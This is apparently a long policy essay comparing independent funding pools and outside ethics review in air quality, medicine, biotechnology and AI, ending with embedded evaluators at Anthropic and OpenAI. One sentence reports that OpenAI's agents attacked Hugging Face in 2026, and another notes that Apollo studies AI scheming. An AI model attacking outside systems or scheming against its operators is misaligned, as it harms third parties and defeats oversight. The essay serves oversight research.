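The Health Effects Institute's best-known work is a reanalysis of two large American studies from the 1990s that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The EPA relied on the studies when it tightened its standards in 1997, but industry critics doubted the findings and demanded the raw data. The institute arranged for a new team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main results. Critics could hardly dismiss this as the government's science, because vehicle makers had provided about half of the institute's funding. The institute's *Energy Research Program*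 (2025) claims a "prominent and critical role" in informing US air quality standards, and the reanalysis alone partly justifies that claim.

Much of the institute's credibility comes from having payers on opposite sides. The EPA would object if the industry tried to shape a study, and the industry would object if the EPA did. This is an advantage over a pool whose payers all want the same answer.

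It also makes the government's share essential, and that share is not secure. The EPA's *FY 2026 Budget Overview* (2025) proposed to cut the agency's budget by 54 percent, to $4.16 billion. A president's budget is only a request to Congress, and HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, lists an EPA award towards the institute's plan for 2025–2030. But if the EPA stopped paying, the vehicle makers would support the institute almost alone. The public payer's withdrawal looks like a greater risk here than the companies' withdrawal, which is what people usually worry about in such a pool.

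### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Italy went further with a 2003 law that requires drug companies to give the Italian Medicines Agency 5 percent of their annual spending on promoting drugs to doctors, excluding the salaries of their own staff. Half of the money buys drugs for patients with rare or serious diseases, and the other half funds independent research, drug safety monitoring and information for doctors. In its early years, the levy raised tens of millions of euros a year.

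The agency issued its first call for research in 2005. It chooses the topics, researchers at universities, hospitals and non-profit institutes apply, and expert reviewers assess the proposals. A company that dislikes a trial can leave the pool only by giving up promotion in Italy.

Drug companies would have had little reason to run some of the trials. TOSCA.IT compared two kinds of older, inexpensive diabetes drugs in about 3,000 patients and found no difference in heart attacks, strokes and similar events, though one kind caused fewer episodes of low blood sugar. ShortHER tested whether women with breast cancer could take the expensive drug trastuzumab for nine weeks instead of a year. The manufacturer would have lost a great deal of revenue if the shorter course had proved as good. The trial could not show that it was, although the shorter course was easier on the heart.

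The levy moves influence from the companies to the state. The agency that awards the money also approves drugs and negotiates their prices, so it has interests of its own. Researchers also have to wait until it decides to issue a call for proposals, and the income depends on how much companies spend on promotion. Still, of the three arrangements, this one leaves the companies with the least control.

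### AI companies' own pools

Several funds now pay for AI safety research outside the companies. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up. The UK government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. Private donors give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Longview Philanthropy, which manages the Frontier AI Fund.

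| Fund | Size | Who pays | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million since 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn | An outside institute until 2025, now the Frontier Model Forum |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia; OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; charities and investors | A selection board, after review by an expert panel |
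| Coefficient Giving | $26 million in 2026 to one recipient, Epoch AI | Chiefly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Its own staff |
| Frontier AI Fund | Grants to 18 organisations in its first nine months | Private donors | Longview Philanthropy's staff |

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally administered the AI Safety Fund, which kept the payers separate from the recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains that Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and that the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The fund has lost that separation because the Forum, which now awards the money, is the payers' own association.

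There is no sign that the companies have used this to reward their friends. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The fund had called for those proposals in late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge. The projects cover biological weapons, hacking, AI agents and similar dangers, but none of their titles concerns the conduct of the companies that paid. One recipient, Apollo Research, also tests models for AI developers, so it now has a grant from an industry body whose members it judges. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects.

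### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is closer to the Health Effects Institute because both governments and companies fund it. It opened with £15 million in July 2025 and had £27 million by February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

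According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), institute staff do the first screening and help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. Those staff then step aside, a separate panel assesses the full applications, and a selection board decides. The criteria are relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. Recipients own their results but must grant the project a free licence to use them.

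OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant does not influence the selection process. This is easy to believe for the first round, because experts had already reviewed the pool of proposals that OpenAI's money went to.

The rules still leave funders some discretion. Certain funders may score applications by their own methods. The institute decides publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project. Some for-profit applicants receive venture capital in exchange for shares, so those funders gain if the research becomes a successful product. Amazon Web Services has also offered computing credits, worth up to £5 million according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research institute that takes part in the project.

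Some of the project's advisers also have ties to the industry. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven advisers, including a research scientist at Google DeepMind. This tie matters little because Google is not among the donors. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, is listed only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. The list should have disclosed this connection, even though the advisers guide the project's research focus and do not award the grants, and nothing suggests that Kolter favoured OpenAI.

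The bigger weakness is that nobody has to keep paying. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of grants for that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had left a company job hoping for a second grant would have been in a difficult position. The ELSI programme, by contrast, has received funding every year since 1990, largely because a law requires it.

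The project also covers only part of what a safety team does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* includes research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them. These problems are important, and the companies want them solved. But neither fund was set up to determine whether a particular company released a particular model too early.

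### Donors with shares in AI companies

Philanthropists fund much of the work that companies and governments do not. Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.) Single grants have since become much larger. Epoch AI's *Funders* page records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, more than twice the original size of the AI Safety Fund. Epoch measures AI progress and does not audit companies, but outsiders rely on its figures.

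Private donors can act faster than a government and can pay for criticism of it, but they answer to fewer people. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page describes a private fund whose managers award grants at their discretion. The page offers a report on the fund's spending to people considering giving more than $100,000.

Several of the main donors have had a financial interest in an AI company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Other investors in the round included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences. Together, the three have funded a large share of independent AI safety work.

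One innocent explanation is that people who worry about AI may both invest in a company that promises to be careful and fund those who check on it. None of the three is known to have pressured a grantee. But an investor in Anthropic stands to lose money if an assessor finds its models unsafe, which is a conflict of interest whatever the investor's motives. The donor lists of the AI Safety Fund and its recipients would be more useful if they showed which donors still held shares, and in which companies.

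### How METR pays for its assessments

METR is a non-profit organisation that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. It has assessed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and accepts no payment for this work. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It publishes their names but not the total they give.

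METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier account of METR's remaining conflicts, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* said that certain individual donations could not come from senior decision-makers and had to stay below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls significant. Companies normally charge by the amount of text processed, and testing an AI agent can take a lot of computing, so the free use is worth considerable money. A company could withdraw it after a harsh report, and METR would then have to pay or test less. A donor could cover the bill, but only the company can grant access to a model it has not released.

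Refusing payment is the best way for a single assessor to avoid conflicts of interest, and METR's reputation probably owes a lot to it. The whole field would find this hard to copy, because each new assessor would need its own philanthropists, and many of the likeliest ones have the ties described above. Some of METR's own donors have such ties, including Schmidt Sciences and Jane Street, which has invested in Anthropic. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. A levy would let the companies pay for assessments without choosing the assessor.

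### How much a levy could raise

The sums need not be large for the companies. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 on data centres, equipment and other long-lasting assets. A levy of 0.1 percent on that capital spending, for example, would come to at most $205 million.

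That is about twenty times the original AI Safety Fund. It is between five and six times the Alignment Project, whose £27 million is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift. It is also nearly nine times the ELSI budget for 2023, although the rate is fifty times lower than ELSI's 5 percent. (The comparison of rates is rough, since ELSI's share comes out of research grants and not out of buildings and equipment.)

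A levy should be based on spending on computing, whether a company owns the machines or rents them. Capital spending alone would be a convenient basis because listed companies have to report it, but it would be unfair. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a large part of what they use appears in other companies' accounts. The levy should also cover every frontier AI developer, because a pool with a single payer would depend on that payer.

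It is less clear whether researchers could use so much money well. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications, which suggests that many people want grants, but we don't know how many of those proposals were good. A new pool could start with a lower rate and raise it as the field grew, as the genome project did in going from 3 percent to 5 percent.

### Paying a company's own safety team

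A funding pool works best for outsiders, such as university researchers or organisations like METR, who can take their whole income from it and owe the companies nothing. An outside grant changes little for a company's safety team as long as the company still decides its members' salaries, shares and promotions.

One way around this is secondment, in which the pool hires a researcher, pays their salary and lends them to an AI company for perhaps two years. The company could not cut the researcher's pay or offer them shares. It could still refuse access or end the placement, and if it could pick whom to accept, it could cherry-pick researchers again. The pool should therefore choose the researcher and let the company object only on stated grounds, such as security. The pool would also need to bar researchers from taking a job at the company soon afterwards, because someone on an ordinary salary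 might go easy on a future employer who could pay several times as much.

Seconded staff could check whether a test of dangerous abilities was sound, or review the evidence behind a decision to release a model. They would find it harder to train models to behave safely, which takes years of close work with the people who build them, so a company could not rely on secondment for its whole safety team.

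The other option is a ring-fenced budget. The company would promise the safety team a fixed amount of money and computing power for several years, and managers could not divert it to other work. The budget should include computing power because the team can test very little without it. The team, not product managers, would decide how to spend the budget.

In the ELSI programme, the nearest precedent, Congress protected the budget for three decades, but the working group that used its position to make policy lasted only a few years. A company's promise of funding is weaker, since the board that makes it can usually withdraw it. The company could bind itself more firmly by paying the money into a trust at the start, but it could still replace the head of the team, who decides how to spend the budget, with someone more agreeable.

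Companies could also remove one conflict of interest without a pool by paying safety staff in cash instead of shares. The cash would have to match the value of the shares, or safety work would pay less than other research and good researchers would move to building more capable models. At a company whose shares are rising fast, staff might still refuse the cash because they expect the shares to be worth far more later.

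## Outside ethics review in medicine and biotechnology

Unlike a funding pool, which changes who pays for ethics work, outside review changes who does the judging. People who don't work for a company examine its plans or conduct and, in the strongest version, publish what they find. The rules vary widely, mainly in who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, what they see, whether the company must obey them, and whether the public can read their conclusions.

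Two stem-cell companies, Geron and Advanced Cell Technology, set up ethics advisory boards between 1998 and 2000. Companies that test drugs and medical devices on people often hire commercial institutional review boards (IRBs). A committee at New York University advises Johnson & Johnson on compassionate use, which means giving seriously ill patients a drug that regulators have not yet approved.

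| | Geron's board | Advanced Cell Technology's board | Commercial IRB | NYU committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers | The company | The company, later with the chair's help | The IRB picks its members, but the company picks the IRB | NYU |
| Who pays | The company, a small daily fee | The company, $200 a day, which several members declined | The company whose trial it reviews | Johnson & Johnson |
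| What they see | The aims and methods of the stem-cell research | In principle, anything they ask for | The documents the company submits | Requests that company doctors have already screened |
| Does the decision bind? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Is it published? | Yes, in 1999 | Members may write about the company | Not normally | Methods and totals, but not single decisions |

### Geron's board

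Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but in the 1990s scientists could obtain them only by destroying embryos. Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, funded research at three American universities to isolate the cells. *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*, a Stanford business school case (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004), reports that Geron's managers expected a public argument and wanted outsiders to evaluate the ethics of the work. Thomas Okarma, the vice president for research, set up an ethics advisory board in 1998.

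In December of that year, Okarma told a Senate hearing that the board's members, ethicists from several religious traditions, had unanimously agreed that the research could be ethical under certain conditions. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-939*, tissue donors had to give informed consent, nobody was allowed to clone a human being, and an independent ethics board, as well as an IRB, had to assess each research protocol. Geron also had to treat the cells with "appropriate respect" and show concern for global justice, conditions too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Okarma said that Geron followed all the conditions and would continue to.

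The board then published its reasoning in the *Hastings Center Report* as "Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells" (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999). Anyone could read and dispute the argument, whereas confidentiality agreements keep most corporate ethics advice private.

Publication helped Geron too. Michael West, who had left Geron to run Advanced Cell Technology, told Brian that Geron put the board's proceedings and proposed guidelines online the day the scientific papers appeared, which made the company look well prepared. West claimed credit for starting the board, so his account is not neutral, but a favourable report was clearly valuable to Geron that day.

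Critics had noticed the problem that Rasmussen later called cherry picking. Daniel Callahan, a co-founder of the Hastings Center, called it "shopping around", as quoted in First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*. He meant the whole industry, but the remark fits Geron. At the Senate hearing, Richard Doerflinger of the US Catholic bishops' conference argued that no medical benefit could justify destroying embryos. Millions of Americans agreed with him, but nobody on Geron's board did. Readers can conclude from a unanimous verdict by such a panel that a respectable case for the research exists, but not how many ethicists would accept it.

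*Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves* (Elias, 2001) quotes Ronald Cole-Turner, a professor of religion who favoured stem-cell work, as seeing "at least the appearance that the companies are buying their ethics". Laurie Zoloth, who served on Geron's board, later told Brian that a company board is worthwhile only if its members feel responsible to the public and are prepared to leave and make their disagreements known.

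The board could not stop an experiment, because Geron had no obligation to follow its advice. But if Geron had started work on cloning people, anyone could have pointed to the published conditions to show that the company had broken its promise. Geron also decided what the board would look at. When an acquisition gave the company the ability to clone animals in its own laboratories, Okarma, the executive who had created the board, had to consider whether its mandate should change.

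### Advanced Cell Technology's board

Advanced Cell Technology began hiring ethics advisers after a publicity disaster, when news leaked that it was combining human material with cow eggs. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* reported that the company hired them to do better next time and to shield itself from criticism.

West told Brian that he had wanted to give the board a veto, but that a lawyer said this would breach his duty to shareholders. He settled for what he called the "power of the pen". Members could attend meetings and see whatever they asked for. They could write what they liked about the company, except for proprietary technical data, and could denounce it in the *New York Times*. The lawyer may have been overcautious, since companies often sign contracts that restrict what their managers can do later. But West had evidently accepted the lawyer's view by 2001, when he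 told Elias that shareholders would consider him irresponsible if he let the board veto research.

Ronald Green, the board's chair, refused to give Elias the guidelines but gave him a summary. The guidelines were far more precise than Geron's. Laboratory staff had to count, photograph and videotape the eggs, check them every 12 hours from the sixth day for signs of growth, and destroy them by the thirteenth day in front of two researchers who were not running the experiment. An inspector could easily check rules like these. But they did not address whether the research should happen at all, which was the question that divided the public, and the time limit did little to constrain the company because the cells become less useful to scientists after about two weeks.

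The narrow scope was deliberate. Minutes of the board's first meeting, at a Boston airport hotel in August 2000, describe the issue as how to "ethically optimize" a study that used human eggs. One member told Brian that they hadn't wanted arguments about whether scientists could use embryos, only about matters such as how many to use. Another compared the board to the committees that review animal experiments, which can't function with a member who rejects all such experiments. Limiting the scope this way is a sensible way to get usable advice, but it makes the board's approval poor evidence that the research itself was acceptable.

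Money had little to do with it. Members could claim $200 a day, the National Institutes of Health rate, but several declined it, and the company sometimes took months to pay the others. One member admitted joining with a bias in favour of the company's mission.

Glenn McGee's resignation over the cloning of endangered animals was the first real test of whether board members could influence the company by publishing their objections. His case was weaker than it first looked, since he had never attended a meeting and the company had published its animal-cloning paper before the board first met. Even so, West apologised at a Senate hearing in 2001 for not telling every member about the work. The promise that members could see anything they asked for was flawed, because McGee had not known there was anything to ask about. He did not publish his resignation letter until July 2001, so the public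 learned of his complaint more than eight months late. The complaint embarrassed the company but did not stop any of its work.

The remaining members defended their work in *Overseeing Research on Therapeutic Cloning* (2002), which argued that the company's scientists and managers had paid attention to them. As an example, they described a scientist who asked for their advice and then changed a project involving one of his most vigorous cell lines. This suggests that the board had some influence, though the evidence comes from its own members. The board also explained some of its reasoning publicly in Scientific American's *The Ethical Considerations*, reporting that most members did not regard a cloned cluster of cells as the equal of an ordinary embryo.

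An adviser's freedom to denounce a company publicly also allows the adviser to promote it. In August 2006 Advanced Cell Technology announced a method of making stem cells from single cells taken from embryos. The method might one day leave the embryo unharmed, but no embryo survived the experiments. The *Washington Post* quoted Green as saying that the new cell line came from an embryo that was "in no way harmed or destroyed". Green reportedly said that the newspaper had misquoted him. In First Things' *ACT's Bioethics Adviser Fails to Slip Off the Non Credibility Hook*, a hostile critic doubted this and pointed to a statement signed by Green that cited the board's oversight of the work. Two senators scolded company officials over the announcement at a Senate hearing, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Text from ACT's Ethics Chair to U.S. Senate Subcommittee* (2006), and Green appeared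 at the same hearing as chair of the company's ethics board.

The company halted its work on cloning human cells in late 2002 only because it ran out of money. Green wrote in *Under advisement* that President Bush's support for a ban on such cloning had frightened off investors.

### Commercial review boards

Unlike these two boards, an IRB has the authority to refuse a trial or demand changes. It must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, none with a conflict of interest in the project under review.

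Universities and hospitals used to run most IRBs. Many companies now send their trials to independent IRBs, which are private businesses separate from the organisation doing the research. The company pays for the review and chooses which board to hire.

A commercial board has an advantage over a hospital IRB like Elliott's because its members are not judging their colleagues and no client can dismiss them. But a client can take its next trial elsewhere, so a board that often refuses approval may lose business to one that doesn't.

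### The 2009 undercover test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested the system with a series of fakes between January 2008 and March 2009. Kutz (2009) described the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

The investigators first invented an IRB with made-up officials, a mailbox for an address, and advertisements that promised "Fast Approval!" Six real companies contacted it, and one submitted plans to add a clinic to an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery. The fake board could have authorised this without registering with any federal agency, because the research was privately funded and did not involve a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated. The GAO turned the company away and destroyed its documents.

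Next, the investigators invented a medical device company and submitted an "assurance" for it to the Department of Health and Human Services. An assurance is a formal promise to follow the research rules, and it is required for federal research money. The application named the fake IRB as the company's reviewer, and the department approved it. The department had three employees to process about 300 IRB registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true.

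The fake company then asked three real commercial IRBs to approve a trial of a surgical adhesive gel for women. The gel closely resembled products that the FDA treats as posing a significant risk. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection* reported that the investigators based their proposal on a real one rejected some years earlier. They left parts of it vague and forged a medical licence and a CV for the lead researcher.

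Coast IRB, a Colorado firm named in ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, approved the trial unanimously. It asked for small changes, mainly a consent form that could be understood at a fifth-grade reading level. The board described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". It accepted the false claim that the FDA had already cleared the product, which it could have checked with a quick search of the FDA's online database, and it never asked to see the animal studies mentioned in the proposal.

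Entrepreneurial Medicine's *Sting Operation Exposes Gaps in Oversight of Human Experiments* (2012) names the two boards that did much better, Argus IRB of Arizona and Fox IRB of Illinois. One asked for the animal study results, and its manager worried that the gel could cause infections. The other asked for the diagram the surgeon would use to mark incisions. It voted unanimously to reject the trial, and a member with 15 years' experience called it the riskiest thing he had ever seen there. The investigators couldn't answer the boards' questions and withdrew. None of the three boards noticed that the licence and the CV were forged.

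The test doesn't show how many commercial boards are careless, because the GAO approached only three and picked ones that required less initial paperwork than others. It also doesn't show whether Coast was protecting its income or was just bad at its job. The two refusals are encouraging, but Argus and Fox gave up only one small trial from an unknown customer. A more revealing test would be whether a board rejects a trial from a large drug company that sends it dozens a year.

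Researchers had named Coast as their reviewer in more than 70 federal assurances, and it had approved drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies. It closed within weeks of the hearing, after the FDA intervened. The government had already decided to require IRBs that review FDA-regulated products to register from July 2009, but registration alone would not have exposed the GAO's invented board, which had registered without difficulty. Health department officials said closer checks of registrations would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

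Commercial boards have grown more important since then. The GAO reported in 2023 that independent IRBs' share of reviews of experimental-drug research rose from about a quarter in 2012 to nearly half in 2021. More trials therefore depend on reviewers whom the companies choose, and the GAO found that federal agencies inspected relatively few IRBs of any kind. These findings don't show that the boards' reviews have got worse.

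### The Johnson & Johnson committee

In 2015, Johnson & Johnson's drug division, Janssen, was testing daratumumab, a promising treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Supplies were short, and patients who had run out of other options would want the drug before its approval. Another company had recently faced a public campaign over its response to a request for an experimental drug for a patient named Josh Hardy. Johnson & Johnson asked the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, by then at NYU, for help, which led to the creation of the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC).

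NYU, not the company, chose the members and ran the committee. The committee began with ten doctors, ethicists and patient representatives from five countries. Johnson & Johnson paid for the staff and administration and offered voting members an hourly fee, which some accepted. Caplan and the deputy chair took no pay and had no vote. NYU kept the other members' names secret during the pilot so that patients and their supporters could not lobby them.

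Patients' doctors sent requests to the company on a standard form. Company doctors rejected a request if the drug looked too risky for the patient, or if the patient could try an approved treatment or join a trial. They removed names, nationality and gender from the rest and passed them to the committee, which met online every week. Company staff could join the discussion, but only three rotating members voted: a doctor, an ethicist and a patient representative. The committee aimed to answer within five working days and dealt with all six emergency requests within one.

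The committee looked mainly at whether the drug was likely to help and unlikely to harm. If there was not enough of the drug for everyone, it could break ties by age, whether other people depended entirely on the patient, and whether the patient had taken part in a clinical trial. It did not consider patients' jobs, income or marital status. Some members remembered a Seattle committee that had caused outrage in the 1960s by using social criteria to decide who got kidney dialysis.

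Janssen received 331 requests for compassionate use in the 19 months from July 2015, and doctors withdrew seven of them (Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher, 2019, *A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use*).

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Considered by Janssen | 324 |
| Rejected by Janssen before reaching the committee | 144 |
| Sent to the committee | 180 |
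| Recommended by the committee | 163 |
| Approved by Janssen | 165 |

Janssen granted every request the committee recommended. It also granted two that the committee had first declined, after the patients' doctors sent more information. At least 145 patients started treatment under the programme. The company resupplied patients whose doctors thought the drug was working, but it did not collect results, so nobody knows how well the patients did.

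The perfect record of compliance was not a hard test of the committee's independence. The shortage eased within months, so the committee seldom had to choose between patients. It approved nine in ten of the requests it reviewed, and the company had already set up a programme to give the drug away. The company also decided how much of the drug was available and turned down 44 percent of requests before the committee saw them. Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* shows that most of these rejections had straightforward grounds, because 62 patients faced an unfavourable or unknown risk and 56 had another treatment, trial or access programme open to them. We would learn more about the committee's independence from a case in which it recommended something the company badly wanted to avoid.

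Most of the people who judged the pilot a success had run it. NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* says that an outside assessor also thought it had succeeded, but does not name the assessor. The 2019 paper declared no potential conflicts of interest, although it disclosed that Johnson & Johnson had sponsored the committee. However, NYU treats the work as research, so members are free to write and lecture about it. They have done so in enough detail for outsiders to see the pilot's limits.

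Some critics suspected from the start that the company was handing over painful decisions to limit its liability or improve its image. MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan write in *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years* that others feared NYU would seem to endorse a product. The company probably did gain some protection from blame. The arrangement could also benefit patients, because a committee that doesn't know their names cannot favour the famous or the well connected.

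The committee's role has since changed. MacCracken and colleagues, who work for Johnson & Johnson and NYU, wrote in 2025 that the company now reviews requests itself and asks the committee only about unusual ones. It also consults the committee on its plans for access to each new drug. The committee has therefore gained a say in the criteria, but it no longer reviews most individual requests, and the company mostly decides which requests the committee sees.

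### Binding power, publication and choice of reviewer

Coast's approval would have been enough to start the trial, even though two other boards thought the proposal was terrible. When the GAO later interviewed one of those two boards, an employee asked whether anyone else had approved it, so the boards evidently did not know about each other's decisions. A binding decision is much less effective if the company can apply to another board without disclosing the first decision. Even an honest company that prefers quick reviews will tend to hire less demanding boards, and the demanding ones will lose customers.

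The mildest remedy would be to make companies tell each new board about earlier refusals. A stronger one would have a public body assign the board and pay it from a funding pool, so that a strict reviewer would not lose income. But a company that cannot choose another board needs some protection against a mistaken or hostile reviewer, so it should be able to appeal to a second board that sees the first one's reasons. A careless board with guaranteed work could also approve bad trials for years. Regular undercover tests like the GAO's would help to catch such boards.

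Few people outside Coast knew how closely it read proposals until the GAO obtained its minutes. If IRBs published their decisions and reasons, with trade secrets removed, patients and researchers could compare them.

It matters whether reviewers are required to publish or only allowed to. Members of Advanced Cell Technology's board were free to criticise the company, but each had to decide whether a problem was worth a public quarrel with people they knew and mostly agreed with. Their silence could mean that they saw no problems or that nobody wanted the quarrel. If they had been required to report every year, publishing criticism would have been routine. Geron's board published only once, and its conclusion suited the company, so we don't know whether Geron would have been as open about an unfavourable one.

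When outside ethicists can publish their advice but not enforce it, their influence depends on an audience that can penalize the company for ignoring it. Johnson & Johnson sells to doctors and hospitals around the world and would look bad if it overruled an NYU committee on a dying patient's case. A small firm like Advanced Cell Technology, whose investors had already accepted controversy, had less to fear from a critical article.

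An AI developer that lets outsiders review a model before release would have to settle the same three matters. The choice of reviewer would be the most dangerous of these to leave to the developer. Coast advertised the speed of its reviews, and a developer trying to release a model before its rivals would value speed even more than a drug company does. NYU's committee is easier to copy. When a developer restricts a powerful model to selected users, a university committee could judge requests for access without knowing who made them. It should see every request, including those the developer wants to refuse.

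## Outside assessors inside AI companies

The first outside reviewers at AI companies sat on advisory boards much like those of the stem-cell firms. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let outsiders work on their premises as embedded assessors. The questions that arise in medicine about appointment, pay, access, authority and publication apply to both arrangements.

### Google's council and Axon's board

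On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology. It planned four meetings that year and a public report on the discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council after nine days, before it met.

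Geron had left opponents of its research off its board. Google sought a wider range of opinion but could not get its own staff to accept it. Because Google had chosen every member itself, employees saw each appointment as a sign of what the company was willing to endorse. If a university or another outside body had made the appointments, Google would have faced less pressure from its staff.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its AI ethics board for much longer. The company set it up in 2018 and a year later took its advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. The board objected in public, nine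 members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days.

Glenn McGee's resignation had not stopped anything at Advanced Cell Technology. Axon had more to lose from resignations, since it sells to police forces whose budgets depend on elected officials. But a board member can resign only once, and Axon had now lost most of the people who had talked it out of face recognition and could choose their replacements.

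Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, treat failures like these as design problems. They identify five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those bind the company, and its resources. They set out options for each but do not recommend a single model. Google's council failed because of a dispute over its members. Axon's board had credible members and a clear vote, but the company could ignore the vote.

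### The pledges of September 2026

Until recently, outside safety checks usually tested a single model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had received early versions and release candidates of its o3 model. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they reveal little about how the company trained it, what staff use it for before release, or whether anyone would notice it misbehaving.

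In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and outsiders began asking to examine AI companies more closely. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

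The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a collective pledge, dates from the same month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise is easy to keep, because a company could pick its partner and satisfy the terms with either a permanent team of outsiders or one short project on a subject of its choosing. OpenAI later presented its own, narrower programme as fulfilling the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, found that plausible but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger promise.

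### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from the non-profit assessor METR had started work under the new arrangement. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Syzov also reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

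METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still redact material before publication, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged communications, and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

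This contract is good by the standards of corporate ethics advice, most of which stays confidential. Legal privilege is the category to watch, because a company can partly control how much of its safety work goes through its lawyers.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It gives these organisations less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators are that they have expertise, hold no shares in the company they judge, and do not depend on that company for money or operations. A consulting firm with many corporate clients would find the last condition harder to meet than METR, which refuses payment from the companies it evaluates.

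Access alone does not make an assessment sound, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the arrangement in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also asked for expertise and for tests that others can repeat, though a test is difficult to repeat if only six people have seen the data.

### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which received a defined task. Apollo studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who run them. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that investigates model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside models.

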